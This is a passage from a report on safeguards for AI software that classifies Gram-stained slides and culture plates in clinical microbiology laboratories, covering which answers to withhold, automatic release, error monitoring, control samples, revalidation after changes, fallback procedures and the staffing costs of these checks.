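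That shows the idea can work, but the test may have included images from slides used to train the network. There were about seven images per slide, and the team did not say that it kept all the images from each slide in either the training set or the test set. The study also did not measure whether the gate prevented any misreadings. Neither a gate nor control slides of known Gram-positive and Gram-negative bacteria can detect patients' bacteria that stain the wrong colour on a properly made slide, like the *Acinetobacter* in Dhahran. A laboratory should still stain control slides alongside patients' slides to check that the stain worked.

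### Which answers to withhold

Furui Ebisawa and colleagues propose withholding "none" and "mixed" answers until a specialist has looked. The table applies this rule to their published results.

| | Aerobic bottles | Anaerobic bottles |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 378 | 270 |
| Answers withheld | 100 | 54 |
| Errors among the withheld answers | 71 of 93 | 36 of 63 |
| Wrong answers among those released | 22 of 278 (8%) | 27 of 216 (12.5%) |

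The rule is efficient, since about two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong. But it catches none of the app's 12 colour errors, because the app named a single type of organism each time. To protect patients from these errors, the hospital needs either a person to check the answers that the rule doesn't withhold, or an agreement that doctors may add drugs based on the app's report but not stop them.

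The team also offers a milder option, reporting a "mixed" answer as "positive". The doctor then learns that the app found organisms in the bottle, but is not told their number or colour, which would often be wrong.

### Which results to release automatically

Negative screening swabs and negative urine cultures are the best candidates for automatic release, because the software has performed well on them and most samples are negative. Blood slides on which the software finds nothing are the worst candidates. Even for urine, the laboratory should use the request form to identify groups of patients whose cultures a person always checks, whatever the software finds. Pregnant women are one such group, since they may have no symptoms to prompt a second culture.

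CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* recommends that laboratories validate and monitor the algorithms that release results. Validation has to cover every step until the result is in the patient's record. Alby and Culbreath include the transmission of results to the laboratory's computer system among the things to verify. In the WASPLab fault of 2026, a technician's correction could be lost during that transmission. A laboratory can test for this by changing some of the software's suggestions for invented patients and then checking whether the changes appear in their records.

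### Comparing answers with culture

For blood slides, the laboratory can check nearly every answer against the culture result within a day or two, without extra testing. Another US rule, 42 CFR 493.1281, seems to require a similar check. According to its text on FindLaw, a laboratory must have a system to identify results that look inconsistent with the patient's diagnosis or other tests. A laboratory that runs the same test by different methods must also compare them twice a year. That comparison requirement would probably apply to a hospital where people read slides by day and software reads them at night.

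The comparison is more useful if the laboratory decides in advance what will trigger an investigation. Suppose the software misreads 1% of 400 slides a month, or four on average, and the laboratory investigates whenever it counts ten or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in ten years. If a new batch of stain raised the error rate to 4%, the count would reach ten in 96% of months. This method works badly for yeasts because there are only 28 slides a month, so the laboratory would have to look at each missed yeast individually.

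*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, published in November 2026, also recommends setting triggers before deployment and notes that no single threshold suits every system. The paper is about biosensors, but its reasoning also applies to image classifiers.

### Re-reading released negatives

Plates that software releases as negative get no later test, so the laboratory has to add its own check. It can set aside a random share of these plates before the machine discards them and have a technician read them without knowing how the software classified them. The laboratory should also mix in a few positive plates, or the technician will come to expect every plate to be negative.

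Halifax, with about 38,000 negative urine cultures a year, could re-read 5% of them, or 1,900. At the 42 seconds per plate that Chiu and colleagues measured for manual sorting, this would take about 22 hours a year. If 0.1% of the negatives, or 38, were wrong, the laboratory would find about two of them. This would do little for individual patients, but it would help the laboratory notice a rise in the error rate. If the rate rose to 1%, the laboratory would find an error about every three weeks instead of every six months.

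The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Response to FDA Measuring and Evaluating AI Performance* (2025) suggests an easier method, watching for unexplained changes in the share of positive results. This can detect a sudden breakdown but not a modest decline. Halifax processes about 5,400 urine cultures a month, and the share of negatives would vary by up to about 1.3 percentage points by chance alone. If the software began to miss 3% of positive cultures, it would miss 68 a month but raise the share of negatives by less than this chance variation.

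### Control samples

The College also states in its letter that three checks laboratories already carry out for other methods suit AI: daily controls, checks against known samples every six months, and outside tests twice a year. But it warns that a program's results on samples sent from outside may not show how it performs on local ones.

The choice of control determines which faults a laboratory can find. According to Albert, the University of Pittsburgh tests its software every month for detecting acid-fast bacilli, using a standard dataset with known answers. Because the images are stored, this test can reveal a change in the program but not a faulty stain or camera. *Total laboratory automation-based monitoring processes* (Fischer, Cherkaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader check at Geneva University Hospitals, which runs known strains through its automated line to test staining,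 incubation, photography and AI-assisted plate reading together. Neither method would reveal that patients had begun to carry a species the program cannot recognize.

### After a change

A laboratory should test the software again after any change to the stain, camera, agar, bottle or program. DeYoung and colleagues warn that a new way of streaking plates may require the developer to rebuild the algorithm. They also consider it risky to let a program keep learning from samples during routine use, because its behaviour could change without anyone testing the new version.

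When only the program has changed, the laboratory can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and examine those on which they differ. If they differ on 20 of 1,000 images, a person has to look at only those 20. Suppose the new version corrects 12 errors and introduces eight. It is more accurate overall, but if the eight are Gram-negative rods that it now classifies as Gram-positive, the laboratory should keep the old version. To be able to do so, the laboratory needs a contract that prohibits the supplier from updating the program without notice.

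A laboratory cannot use stored images to test a new stain or camera. It needs to photograph the old glass slides again to test a camera, and to prepare fresh smears to test a stain, preferably from the same broth, with some stained the old way and some the new way.

### When the system fails

US rules require the procedure manual to include instructions for staff if a test system stops working. If a slide reader fails, the fallback is a microscope and someone who can use it at any hour. A hospital without such a person at night can arrange for a specialist to read photographs at home. Newitt (2026) reports that the College's revised checklist requires the patient's report to show where a remote reading took place, although a code can replace a home address.

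Staff become a less reliable fallback for the software as they lose practice reading slides. If ten technicians share 400 slides a month and the software handles all but the quarter on which it withholds a result, each technician goes from reading 40 slides to about ten, most of them difficult. The College of American Pathologists requires laboratories to check at least once a year that staff read microscopy consistently (MIC.11350), according to CAP Today. Once a year is probably not often enough for people who rarely read slides.

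Galveston's pathology department protects slide-reading skill during training. Albert reports that its junior doctors learn on glass slides and have no accounts for the cancer software, and that more advanced trainees get access after six months. A microbiology laboratory could have technicians read a random share of slides before they see the software's answer. This would keep them in practice and provide the comparison needed for monitoring.

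### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard returns work to staff, often at hours when the laboratory has too few of them. In the laboratory with 400 positive bottles a month, about 220 would signal at night if the pattern were the same as in Pavia. If the laboratory withheld answers at the rate seen for aerobic bottles in the Japanese trial, it would hold 58 until morning and release 162, of which about 13 would be wrong. Fewer would be wrong with an ordinary mix of organisms, but specialists would probably misread only about two of the 162. The hospital would have to decide whether getting about 150 correct answers earlier is worth 11 additional wrong ones.

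Too many referrals can also make people careless. Albert describes a program at Emory University that alerts doctors to bleeding in the brain. Doctors largely ignored it because many alerts were for patients who had just had brain surgery and were expected to have some bleeding. A technician who finds nothing wrong with 50 referred slides in a row may look less carefully at the next.

A laboratory that cannot apply every safeguard should first keep those that protect against the worst error. For slides read by people, *Performances of automated digital imaging of Gram-stained slides with on-screen reading* describes a second review of every smear as arduous and similarly suggests limiting it to blood cultures and fluids from normally sterile parts of the body.

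### Which safeguards reduce errors

The best direct evidence comes from a study of people reading slides. Jones and White (2025), in *Improving Gram Stain Sensitivity in the Diagnosis of Septic Arthritis*, compared two years at a British hospital, one before and one after its laboratory sought accreditation by retraining staff, encouraging second opinions and saving pictures of doubtful slides. Technicians saw organisms in 11 of 43 infected joint fluids before the changes (25.6%) and in 17 of 38 afterwards (44.7%). The improvement is large but uncertain, because Jones and White's *p* value of 0.035 came from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. The two periods were also five years apart, and the study cannot separate the effect of second opinions from that of training.

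In the Geneva study of on-screen reading, a second look at disputed slides cut disagreements between the microscope and on-screen readings from 22.8% to 7.0%. Accuracy improved much less. Measured against culture, the sensitivity of the microscope readings rose only from 81.3% to 84.1%, partly because the team did not re-examine slides on which both readings had missed the same organism.

Good evidence also supports checking "none" answers on blood slides. In the US laboratory described earlier, the second stain revealed organisms in more than half of the samples where the first reading had missed them. A person did those first readings, but the same check should work on a program's answers.

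Only a calculation from one trial supports withholding "mixed" answers, and nobody appears to have tested the rule in a working laboratory. The Mayo gate can sort good slides from bad, but its effect on misreadings is unknown. Silent runs, random re-reading and repeat tests after a change are justified by strong reasoning rather than direct evidence. They mainly help a laboratory detect mistakes by its software, so they protect patients only if the laboratory is prepared to switch the software off when it finds them.
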